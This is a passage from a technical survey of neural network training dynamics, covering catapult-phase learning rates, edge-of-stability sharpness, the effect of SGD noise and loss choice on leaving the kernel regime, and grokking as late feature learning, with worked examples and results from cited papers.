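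These updates are exact. At infinite width, the terms with $1/n$ vanish, so the kernel stays constant and the output is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda_0$ at each step. At large but finite width, there are three cases.

**When the learning rate is below $2/\lambda_0$**, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $f$ shrinks to zero in a number of steps that does not depend on the width. Over that time $\lambda$ changes by only about $1/n$, so the network stays in the kernel regime.

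**When $\eta$ is between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$**, the output grows at first. $\lambda$ hardly moves until $f^2$ is comparable to $n$, and then the second equation decreases it by large amounts, because $\eta\lambda<4$. The output can't grow forever, since that would push $\lambda$ below zero, and $\lambda$ is a sum of squares. Training also can't settle while $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, because near $f=0$ the $\eta^2f^2/n$ term is negligible and $f$ would start growing again. So $\lambda$ must fall until $\eta\lambda<2$, after which $f$ shrinks to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase, because the loss shoots up before training lands in a flatter region.

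**Above $4/\lambda_0$.** Now $\eta\lambda-4$ is positive. Growth in $f$ raises $\lambda$, which makes $f$ grow faster still, and training diverges.

Take $n=1000$, $\lambda_0=2$ and $f_0=1$. The critical rate is 1 and the maximum rate is 2. At $\eta=1.5$ the updates give:

| Step | $f$ | $\lambda$ | $\eta\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
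| 3 | −7.76 | 1.97 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 14.10 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| 5 | −19.23 | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 8.59 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 2.74 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For the first few steps, the output roughly doubles in size and changes sign at each step, as the linearised network's would. By step 5 it is of the same order as $\sqrt n\approx32$, and the loss is about 370 times its initial value. The output shrinks on the next step even though $\eta\lambda$ is still 2.28, because the $\eta^2f^2/n$ term has reached 0.83 and brings the multiplier to $-0.45$. The same step cuts $\lambda$ from 1.52 to 0.56, and training is stable from then on. The kernel ends at about 0.12, 94% below its initial value.

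At $\eta=0.5$, the first step reduces $f$ from 1 to 0.00025 and $\lambda$ from 2 to 1.9985, and training is practically over. (This rate is $1/\lambda_0$, which is ideal for a single example. At $\eta=0.4$, the output would shrink about fivefold per step.) Both runs use the same network and data, but the kernel changes noticeably only in the run above the critical rate.

The catapult takes slightly longer in wider networks. The output has to grow to about $\sqrt n$, which takes about five doublings at a width of 1,000 and ten at a width of a million, so the number of steps grows as $\log n$. Infinite-width theory with a fixed number of steps does not capture the catapult because the output never gets large enough to change the kernel.

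Lewkowycz and colleagues extended the analysis to many training examples with arbitrary labels. The error grows fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector, and once that component dominates, it approximately follows the same two equations.

### Catapults in ordinary networks

These thresholds might not carry over to deep nonlinear networks, so Lewkowycz and colleagues tested them. They trained wide networks with squared error and plain SGD, including a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. At learning rates below $2/\lambda_0$, the top kernel eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, it fell below $2/\eta$, although in the Wide ResNet it rose first. The spike in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps.

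ReLU networks typically trained at learning rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, three times the predicted maximum of $4/\lambda_0$, while the limit for a network with tanh units was close to the prediction. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may have a separate way of reducing curvature, but they did not identify one.

They also asked which learning rates gave the best test accuracy. The answer depended partly on when training stopped:

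| Network and data | Training stopped | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 512 MNIST digits | at 100% training accuracy or an effective training time of 700,000 | above the critical rate, near $12/\lambda_0$ |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | after 437,000 steps | above the critical rate, near the maximum |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | at equal effective training time | no peak: flat up to the maximum |
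| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | after 12,000 steps | above the critical rate, near the maximum |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | at equal effective training time, then a shared low rate | above the critical rate |

The MNIST run used the full dataset at every step, so SGD noise cannot explain its result. But stopping after a fixed number of steps favours high learning rates, which cover more effective training time. The critical rate for the convolutional network was about $10^{-4}$, so 437,000 steps at that rate amount to an effective time of about 44. When every run was given an effective time of 475, the advantage of high rates disappeared. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that curvature and test accuracy were uncorrelated in that comparison. The Wide ResNet is better evidence that high rates help, but their advantage shrank when the penalty on large weights was strengthened. Lewkowycz and colleagues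 mostly used a single random initialisation per setting.

They also linearised the one-hidden-layer MNIST network twice, once at the start and once after ten steps, when the catapult was over. At learning rates up to about $4/\lambda_0$, the network linearised after ten steps matched the accuracy of the real one. So for this network, a high learning rate made training briefly nonlinear, after which it was linear again with a different kernel.

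With cross-entropy, whether the three phases apply depends on the data. In *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved that a linear network with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), has a catapult phase on a minimal dataset of two identical inputs with opposite labels. A plain linear predictor has no catapult phase on the same data. If its learning rate is too high, it oscillates or its loss levels off above the minimum. The catapult requires layers that multiply each other, because only then can the weights change the kernel. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the three phases do not apply in this form, because the loss has no minimum at any finite weights.

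### A single large gradient step

A gradient step can also change the features substantially without a catapult. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a one-hidden-layer network whose output starts near zero, as under mean-field scaling. They took one gradient step on the first layer, then fitted the output weights on fresh data by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The inputs were random Gaussian vectors, and the labels depended on them only through a single hidden direction, plus noise. The number of examples, the input dimension and the width $N$ all grew in proportion.

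With so few examples relative to the dimension, a broad class of fixed kernels, including the network's initial NTK, can do no better than the best linear function of the input. If the labels depend nonlinearly on the input's component along the hidden direction, these kernels capture none of the nonlinear part.

Ba and colleagues proved that the first gradient is almost a rank-one matrix. The first step moves each hidden unit's weights along the same direction, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels, in proportion to the unit's output weight. Because the labels correlate with the hidden direction, this sum points partly along that direction. What the network gains from the step depends on how the learning rate scales with width.

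If the learning rate stays fixed as the width grows, each weight moves by a vanishing fraction of its size. Above a threshold rate, the common direction still stands out in the weight matrix and aligns with the hidden direction. The new features predict better than the random ones. However, no fixed number of such steps produces a predictor that beats the best linear function. Ba and colleagues describe this case as close to the kernel regime.

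If the learning rate grows as $\sqrt N$, each feature changes by about as much as its initial size, as under μP. The predictor can then do better than the limit for fixed kernels. When both the hidden units and the target use the error function erf, the test error scales as the input dimension divided by the number of examples, so it approaches zero as the number of examples grows.

In the erf case, for example, a hidden unit computes $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa z+\xi)$ after the step, where $z$ is the input's component along the hidden direction, $\xi$ is a random remainder and $\kappa$ measures how far the unit moved. Averaging over many units with the same $\kappa$ removes the remainder but stretches the curve, giving $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa z/\sqrt3)$, so the average over units with $\kappa=\sqrt3$ matches the target exactly. The output weights are random, so units move by different amounts, and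 ridge regression can pick out the useful ones.

The advantage appears only for certain pairs of activation and target. For other pairs, Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation takes more than one step, even if the target depends on a single direction. Their comparison also changes step size and effective training time together, because a step $\sqrt N$ times larger covers $\sqrt N$ times as much effective training time. The theorem for small steps does not cover a number of steps that grows with the dataset, and in simulations its linear description could fail when the first layer trained for longer. The result therefore does not show that one large step can achieve something that many small steps cannot.

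### Progressive sharpening

A learning rate that starts below the critical value can exceed it later, because the curvature changes during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. For wide networks with squared error, it is close to the top kernel eigenvalue. They trained with the full dataset at every step, which removes SGD noise. While the sharpness was below $2/\eta$, it nearly always kept rising, a pattern they called progressive sharpening.

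In one VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. Training started out stable because that rate was half the initial limit of $2/6.3\approx0.32$. However, the sharpness had to rise only to 12.5 to reach $2/\eta$.

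When the sharpness reached $2/\eta$, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of highest curvature, and the swings grew until the loss spiked. The sharpness then hovered at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but still fell over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues named this state the edge of stability. They found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer, with both squared error and cross-entropy.

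The learning rate limited the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut it from $2/200$ to $2/300$ partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold, $2/\eta = 300$. Before reaching the threshold, many networks followed the gradient-flow path at a speed proportional to $\eta$. Plotted against effective training time, their sharpness curves for different learning rates coincided until each reached its own $2/\eta$.

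Progressive sharpening caused by a growing kernel is a departure from the kernel regime. With squared error, the kernel regime has no sharpening, and Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks. The two-layer version of the one-weight model, whose kernel grows by a factor of $1+\gamma$, likewise sharpens noticeably only if $\gamma$ is not small. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows more generally that sharpness rises when the direction that lowers the loss also points towards higher sharpness.

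In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) separated the roles of the network and the optimiser by training a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to 1. They repeated the sweep with a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Each run lasted 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096 images. After they adjusted the learning rate for momentum, which makes the average step larger, all ten optimisers produced nearly the same curves at low and middle rates, and the shape of these curves depended on the architecture. The optimiser mattered only near the edge of stability, where it determined the value at which the sharpness levelled off.

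At the lowest learning rates, the sharpness ended below its starting value, and at middle rates it ended above it. Lee and Lee describe these as two regimes, but since every run had the same number of steps, the regimes also differ in effective training time. The low-rate runs overlapped almost exactly when plotted against effective time. Each had stopped at an earlier point on a shared path, before sharpening began. At high enough rates, the sharpness again settled below its initial value, so progressive sharpening does not always occur.

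### Why the sharpness stays near 2/η

Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training at the edge of stability does not diverge. A quadratic approximation of the loss has fixed curvature, so it predicts swings that grow without limit. The cubic term describes how the curvature changes, and it turns large swings into movement towards lower sharpness.

Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with the loss $e^{-x}y^2$. It describes a valley along the $x$-axis that gets flatter as $x$ increases. Gradient descent gives

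$$y' = (1-2\eta e^{-x})\,y, \qquad x' = x+\eta e^{-x}y^2$$

If the curvature across the valley, $2e^{-x}$, is above $2/\eta$, $y$ swings from side to side, and the swings grow. But $x$ advances in proportion to $y^2$, so larger swings move the point faster into the flatter part of the valley. Once the curvature drops below $2/\eta$, the swings shrink. The catapult model works the same way, with $f$ in the role of $y$ and a falling $\lambda$ in the role of a rising $x$.

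This valley produces a single catapult because nothing in it makes the curvature rise again. In a real network, progressive sharpening raises the curvature again, the swings return and the cycle repeats. Cohen and colleagues suggest viewing the edge of stability as an endless series of "micro-catapults".

Self-stabilisation describes what happens near the threshold. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why training gets there in the first place. Let $d_k$ be the change in the weights at step $k$, and $r_k$ the curvature along that step, averaged over its length. The loss then changes by exactly $-\frac12\|d_k\|^2\left(\frac2\eta-r_k\right)$. Adding this up over $K$ steps gives

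$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|d_k\|^2\Big(\frac{2}{\eta}-r_k\Big) = 2\big[\mathcal L(\theta_0)-\mathcal L(\theta_K)\big]$$

The right-hand side cannot exceed twice the total amount by which the loss can fall. If the weights keep moving, the sum of the squared step lengths on the left keeps growing, so the average curvature weighted by squared step length has to approach $2/\eta$. For example, if $\eta=0.5$, the threshold is 4. If the loss falls by 1 in total and the squared step lengths add up to 100, the average curvature along the steps is 3.98.

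With small steps, the same formula allows an average curvature near zero, because under gradient flow the squared step lengths add up to about $\eta$ times the fall in the loss, which is 0.5 here. So Litman's result applies to runs that keep taking long steps while the loss falls slowly, as happens when the weights swing across a valley. It does not explain why sharpness rises in the first place.

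Most practical training uses small batches, where full-batch sharpness does not reliably settle at any particular value. Cohen and colleagues noted that larger steps and smaller batches both lower sharpness. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that full-batch sharpness alone can mislead in this setting, and instead uses "batch sharpness", the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. According to Lee and Lee's summary of this line of work, batch sharpness under plain SGD has an upper limit of $2/\eta$, and momentum changes that limit by a factor that depends on batch size.

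### Leaving the linear approximation without useful features

A high learning rate can therefore take a finite network out of the kernel regime, but the network doesn't necessarily learn anything useful by leaving, as the one-example model shows. Its output on any input $x$ is $f$ times $x$. The run at $\eta=1.5$ changes the kernel by 94%, but it ends with $f=0$, as does the run at $\eta=0.5$, so both networks output zero for every input.

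The catapult also occurs on the dataset in the proof by Huang and colleagues, which contains no signal. It consists of two identical inputs with opposite labels, so the best any network can do is output zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues hypothesise that catapults help deep networks by bringing activations and gradients into closer alignment, but their evidence for a benefit comes from accuracy comparisons, which gave mixed results at equal effective time.

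Rising sharpness is even weaker evidence of feature learning when the loss is cross-entropy, because the curvature of this loss depends on the network's confidence. If a two-class model assigns probability $p$ to a class, the curvature with respect to its output is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.09 at $p=0.9$. Sharpness can therefore change even in a model whose features stay fixed. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a small ReLU network can rise at every step until it passes $2/\eta$ while the same units stay active on the same inputs. The rise comes from outputs moving closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss is more curved.

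Cohen and colleagues also found that, with cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops near the end of training as the network's predictions become confident, even though the top kernel eigenvalue is still rising. They explicitly do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalisation.

Even self-stabilisation does not require features that can change. Tarmoun and colleagues prove that it occurs in linear classifiers on certain symmetric, separable datasets. As the classifier grows more confident, the logistic loss flattens and the swings die out. A high learning rate still affects the solution, even though the model has no features to learn, because some of the swings can permanently change the weights. After any finite number of steps, the classifier's boundary may therefore differ from the one that gradient descent eventually approaches.

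## Does longer training take a network out of the kernel regime?

Below the critical learning rate there are no catapults, and a network with a small feature-learning strength $\gamma$ starts out close to its linearised version. Longer training can still take it out of the kernel regime if the weights have to move far enough before training stops. This distance depends on the loss, the number of examples and the SGD noise.

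### A network that stops before its features change

In *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification* (2020), Pellegrini and Biroli solved a case in which training ends by itself. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,h-yF)$, where $F$ is the output, $y=\pm1$ is the label and $h$ is the margin. The loss on an example is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least $h$. The example then no longer contributes to the gradient, so training stops when every example has passed the margin.

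The inputs are random Gaussian vectors of dimension $d$, and the label is the sign of the input's component $z$ along one hidden direction. Let $a$ be a unit's output weight and $w$ the component of its input weights along the hidden direction. With infinitely many units and examples, gradient flow gives

$$a = a_0\cosh s + w_0\sinh s, \qquad w = w_0\cosh s + a_0\sinh s, \qquad F = \frac{\sinh(2s)}{2\gamma\sqrt d}\,z$$

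where $s$ starts at zero and grows during training. The weights follow the same path for every $\gamma$, which affects only how fast $s$ grows and how far it has to go. While $s$ is small, the weights move in straight lines by a fraction of about $s$, as in the kernel regime. Once $s$ passes 1, they grow exponentially and $a$ and $w$ become nearly equal, which is feature learning.

Suppose $h=1$ and $d=100$. An example with $z=1$ passes the margin when $\sinh(2s)=20\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.001$ this happens at $s=0.01$, after the weights have changed by about 1%. At $\gamma=1000$ it happens at $s\approx5.3$, after they have grown about a hundredfold.

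An infinite dataset contains examples arbitrarily close to the boundary, where $z$ is almost zero, so $s$ never stops growing and every network eventually leaves the kernel regime. For small $\gamma$, the equation for $s$ implies that the time this takes is proportional to $\gamma^{-3}$, if time is scaled so that the output initially changes at the same speed for every $\gamma$. With a finite dataset, a network with small $\gamma$ fits the last example and stops before it leaves the kernel regime.

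Pellegrini and Biroli confirmed this in simulations with 400 units and 10,000 examples. At $\gamma=0.001$, the weights moved slightly and in straight lines, and the final test error was about 4%. At $\gamma=1000$, the units ended up close to the line $a=w$, and the error was about 2%.

In the model, late training also follows the signal less closely. If a fraction $q$ of $N$ examples is still short of the margin, the pull along the hidden direction is roughly proportional to $q$, while the random pull in other directions is proportional to $\sqrt{q/N}$. When $q$ falls a hundredfold, the random pull falls only tenfold. In a run with 100,000 examples, training and test error diverged around step 50 of 2,000.

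### Losses that never reach zero

Cross-entropy has no such stopping point. It never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, asked how small the loss has to get before a network leaves the kernel regime. They used the exponential loss $e^{-yF}$, which behaves like the logistic loss when the loss is small, and a "diagonal" linear network with $D$ layers:

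$$F(x) = \sum_i (u_i^D - v_i^D)\,x_i$$

All the weights start at the same value $\omega$, so the output starts at zero, and a larger $\omega$ acts like a smaller $\gamma$.

To bring the loss down to $\epsilon$, the outputs on the training examples have to reach about $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Changing each weight by a small fraction $r$ changes the output by about $\omega^D r$, apart from constants. The required change is therefore

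$$r \sim \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\omega^D}$$

Moroshko and colleagues proved that the network stays in the kernel regime as long as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is much smaller than $\omega^D$ and leaves it when the two are comparable.

With two layers and $\omega=100$, the loss must fall to about $10^{-8700}$ before the network visibly departs from the kernel solution, and to about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$ before it gets close to the final solution. Even at $\omega=1$, the loss must fall to about $10^{-434}$, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. The simulations reached such small losses only because each step divided the gradient by the loss.

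With ordinary gradient flow, the loss $\epsilon$ falls roughly as one over the effective training time while the features stay fixed. This means $\log(1/\epsilon)$ grows only as the logarithm of the training time, so the time needed to leave the kernel regime grows exponentially with $\omega^D$. A network trained on such a loss eventually leaves the kernel regime, but with large initial weights no practical run would last long enough.

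Leaving the kernel regime changes which solution the network finds. In the kernel regime, this network approaches the separating classifier whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm, which tends to spread weight over many inputs. Much later, if the examples closest to the boundary stay the same, it approaches the separating classifier with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to rely on a few inputs. At moderate initial scales and realistic losses, the simulations ended between the two.

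### Training time and SGD temperature

The results so far use gradient flow, which has no SGD noise. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) measured how this noise changes the length of training and how far the weights move. They trained a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers and two convolutional ReLU networks with nine and three hidden layers. The tasks were to classify MNIST digits as even or odd and CIFAR-10 images as animals or non-animals.

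The experiments used the hinge loss with a constant learning rate and stopped each run when the training loss was exactly zero. Comparisons between noisy and less noisy training often depend on how many steps each run gets, and letting every run finish avoids this problem. With the hinge loss, multiplying the output by $1/\gamma$ has the same effect as setting the margin to $\gamma$, so the experiments varied $\gamma$ through the margin. The batches were small enough that the learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ affected the results only through the SGD temperature $T=\eta/B$.

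For training sets of 1,024 images, they mapped test error over a grid of $\gamma$ and $T$. The error was lowest in the feature-learning regime, at a temperature roughly proportional to the highest one at which training converged. That maximum temperature did not depend on $\gamma$ in the kernel regime. At large $\gamma$, it fell as $\gamma^{-2/3}$ for the fully connected network and $\gamma^{-4/5}$ for the nine-layer convolutional one. This agrees with the learning-rate limit of $\gamma^{2/L}$ that Atanasov and colleagues found for $L$ layers of weights. Putting $\gamma$ in the margin divides that limit by $\gamma$, which gives an exponent of $-2/3$ for the fully connected network's six layers of weights and $-4/5$ for the convolutional network's ten.

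They then fixed $\gamma$ at about $3\times10^{-5}$, deep in the kernel regime, and varied the temperature and the number of training examples $P$. The effective training time $t^*$ needed to reach zero loss and the relative weight change $\Delta w$ both followed power laws:

$$t^* \sim T\,P^{\,b}, \qquad \Delta w \sim T^{\,\delta}P^{\,c}$$

The network leaves the kernel regime when $\Delta w$ is about 1, which happens at a temperature $T_c$ that falls as $P^{-c/\delta}$. $T_c$ was also measured separately, as the temperature at which test error began to improve.

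| Network and data | $b$ | $c$ | $\delta$ | Predicted $T_c$ | Measured $T_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1 | $P^{-0.4}$ | $P^{-0.5}$ |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 | $P^{-0.5}$ | $P^{-0.5}$ |
| Nine-layer convolutional, MNIST | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 | $P^{-0.4}$ | $P^{-0.5}$ |
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $P^{-0.6}$ | $P^{-0.5}$ |
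| Three-layer convolutional, MNIST | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.9 | $P^{-0.45}$ | $P^{-0.5}$ |
| Three-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | $P^{-0.67}$ | $P^{-0.6}$ |

The exponents come from lining up curves by eye and are uncertain by about 0.2. As a check, Sclocchi and colleagues also plotted test error against weight change instead of temperature, and the improvement began at about the same weight change for every training set size.

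With $b=1.3$, quadrupling the data at the same temperature multiplies the effective training time by $4^{1.3}\approx6$. It also halves the temperature at which the kernel regime ends. If a network trained on 1,000 images leaves the kernel regime at a learning rate of 0.1, the same network trained on 4,000 images with the same batch size leaves it at about 0.05. A run at 0.07 would be in the kernel regime with the smaller dataset and outside it with the larger one. Given the uncertainty in the exponents, the factor of 6 could be from about 4.6 to 8, and the threshold could fall to between 38% and 66% of its old value.

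"Longer" here means a longer effective training time, $t^*$. Since $t^*$ is proportional to $\eta/B$, the number of steps is proportional to $P^b/B$ and does not depend on the learning rate. A higher learning rate moves the network farther in the same number of steps. The number of epochs grows only as $P^{b-1}$, or about 1.5-fold when the data quadruple.

The same kinds of power law held in the feature-learning regime, but only above a threshold temperature. Below that threshold, the weight change did not depend on $T$, because most of the change came from the early growth required to produce a large enough output. Sclocchi and colleagues also trained the fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy and early stopping, and found the same exponents as with the hinge loss in the kernel regime.

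### Why noise makes the weights travel farther

Their explanation starts from the last examples that a network fits, which lie close to the boundary between the classes. Consider a linear classifier $F = w\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for labels given by the sign of $x_1$. Only the first weight $w_1$ is informative, and the rest, $w_\perp$, are useless. With a negligible margin, the classifier fits an example when

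$$\frac{w_1}{\|w_\perp\|} \ge \frac{c_\mu}{|x_1|}$$

where $c_\mu$ is a random number of about size 1 that depends on the example's other components. If $c_\mu=1$ and $|x_1|=0.01$, the informative weight has to be 100 times as large as all the useless weights together. SGD noise inflates the useless weights in proportion to $T$. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the informative weight needed to fit the same example, and training has to last longer to reach it.

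A larger training set raises the required ratio, because the example nearest the boundary is likely to be closer to it. If the density of examples near the boundary scales as $|x_1|^\chi$, the smallest $|x_1|$ among $P$ examples shrinks as $P^{-1/(1+\chi)}$. The informative weight must then grow as $T\,P^{1/(1+\chi)}$. An earlier estimate of $\chi=1.5$ for CIFAR-10, from kernel regression, gives an exponent of 0.4, reasonably close to the 0.5 to 0.6 in the table.

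*On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) solves the training dynamics of this classifier and finds that the training time grows as $T\,P^{\,1+2/(1+\chi)}$. For $\chi=1.5$ the exponent is 1.8, which matches simulations of the linear classifier but is clearly higher than the 1.3 to 1.5 measured for deep networks on CIFAR-10. The classifier also has no features to learn, so it can explain why the weights grow but not what a network gains or loses when that growth takes it out of the kernel regime.

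The explanation holds only when noise is strong and batches are small. At very low temperatures, the margin sets how far the weights have to grow, and SGD behaves like ordinary gradient descent. With batches above a critical size, the first few steps are so large that they determine the final weights. Sclocchi and Wyart predicted that this critical size grows as $P^{1/(1+\chi)}$ in the linear classifier. In a fully connected network on MNIST with a small margin, they measured that it grew roughly as $P^{0.2}$.

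### Two ways out with opposite effects

Raising the temperature and raising $\gamma$ (lowering the output multiplier) both take a network out of the kernel regime, but Sclocchi and colleagues found that they can have opposite effects on test error. For the nine-layer convolutional network trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, raising $\gamma$ from the kernel regime lowered the error, while raising the temperature at small $\gamma$ increased it until training diverged.

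The result depended on the amount of data and the architecture. With more images, the convolutional network's error first rose with temperature and then fell again near the highest workable value. The fully connected network's error on MNIST rose slightly and then improved, even with 1,024 images. These results show that SGD noise does not always act like a smaller initialisation, contrary to what some simpler models had suggested. Sclocchi and colleagues could not say what determines whether noise helps or hurts.

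### Grokking as late feature learning

A late exit from the kernel regime could explain grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network first fits the data in the kernel regime, with features that do not suit the task, and learns better features later.

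The paper's simplest example is a network with one hidden layer that learns a quadratic function of a single direction in a $D$-dimensional input. Each unit computes $h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$ from its weighted input $h$, so $\epsilon$ sets how much of the initial kernel consists of quadratic functions. The kernel's eigenvalue is $1/D$ for linear functions but only $2\epsilon/D^2$ for quadratic ones. A network with fixed features therefore needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples to generalise, which is 5,000 for $D=100$ and $\epsilon=1$. If the network learns features, closer to $D$ examples can be enough.

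For dataset sizes between these two, the network can first reduce its training error by fitting the wrong kind of function. Kumar and colleagues split the test error into parts and found that the network first fit a linear function, which raised the test error. After one to two thousand epochs, its weights began to line up with the relevant direction and the test error fell.

A smaller $\gamma$ lengthened the delay, and a large enough $\gamma$ removed it. Changing $\gamma$ also controlled the delay for MNIST digits and for a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with an adaptive optimiser. Kernels less suited to the task also lengthened the delay, but in the quadratic task they led to lower final error because the network had to learn better features.

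In another test, they replaced the labels with an eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix. The network generalised at once with the top eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalised with the 100th on the available data. So the proposed mechanism requires both an initial kernel that suits the task badly and enough data for the network to find better features.

### Weight decay as a route out

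Many grokking experiments use weight decay, a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ that pulls all the weights towards zero. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that weight decay can make a network leave the kernel regime abruptly. Their theorem covers smooth networks whose output scales as a power of the weights, with large initial weights and an initial output of zero.

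If the initial weights have scale $\omega$, weight decay shrinks them to about $\omega e^{-\lambda\tau}$ after an effective time $\tau$, while their direction barely changes. Shrinking the weights has the same effect as gradually raising $\gamma$. The network leaves the kernel regime when the scale has fallen to about 1, which happens at

$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\omega$$

For $\omega=100$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the delay is about 46,000. Halving the weight decay doubles it, but doubling the initial weights adds only about 7,000. Without weight decay, the delay in Moroshko and colleagues' model grows exponentially with a power of $\omega$.

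Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all possible sums as training data. The network classified every training example correctly within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance. After roughly ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. With a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of $10^{-4}$, the natural timescale $1/\lambda$ corresponds to five million steps, which is the right order of magnitude for the jump. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised perfectly in the end, but without a sharp transition.

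They also constructed the opposite case, which they call "misgrokking". If the labels suit the kernel solution better than the later one, a diagonal linear network reaches 100% test accuracy early, and longer training then lowers it to almost 50%. All the training labels were correct in this example. (With label noise, long training can also bring a feature-learning network's error back towards that of a kernel method.)

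### Other explanations and recent tests

An older explanation of grokking is that it happens because the weight norm falls. Kumar and colleagues gave two counterexamples, the quadratic task and a modular addition task, in which networks without weight decay grokked while their weight norm rose. They argue that large initial weights matter because such weights put the network in the kernel regime. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the norm as unclear.

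With weight decay, the two explanations are hard to separate, because shrinking the weights also moves a network towards feature learning. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses the norm to predict the length of the delay, which in its theory grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions. It presents this as a complement to Lyu and colleagues' result. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise combines the two ideas. In its account, training first converges quickly to the kernel solution, then drifts slowly among solutions that fit the data, towards one with a smaller norm.

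*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another proposed explanation for delayed generalisation, in which networks first learn smooth, low-frequency patterns that may dominate the training set without predicting the test set. The network then generalises only once it learns the higher frequencies that the two sets share. This could happen together with a late exit from the kernel regime, since a fixed kernel also learns some patterns much more slowly than others.

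*Two Speeds of Learning* tested the kernel-regime explanation on modular addition, the composition of permutations, and sparse parity (whether the product of three hidden inputs out of 40 is positive or negative). Its main measure is how few random dimensions the last hidden layer's activities can be projected onto while a straight boundary can still usually separate the classes. Better features need fewer dimensions. About 20% to 80% of the total decrease in this number on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before test accuracy started to rise. If the features had stayed fixed until grokking began, the number should barely have changed by then.

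The measurements suggest that features improved slowly throughout training, while the output layer adapted faster and fitted the training examples in ways that did not carry over to new ones. So these networks did not switch suddenly from fixed to changing features. This is compatible with a milder form of Kumar and colleagues' explanation, in which feature learning is slow at first rather than absent.

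The same tests weaken the evidence from MNIST. The standard way of producing grokking there multiplies the initial weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Under these conditions, the quality of the features declined early in training, and returning to ordinary initial weights and the full dataset removed the delay in generalisation. Kumar and colleagues' experiment shows that changing $\gamma$ can also remove this delay, but the delay may be mostly a product of the unusual set-up. *Position* (2025) similarly attributes grokking in general to a badly chosen initialisation in the kernel regime, and lists several ways to avoid the delay, such as smaller initial weights, a smaller output multiplier or larger target values.

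## Does a high initial learning rate change what a network learns first?

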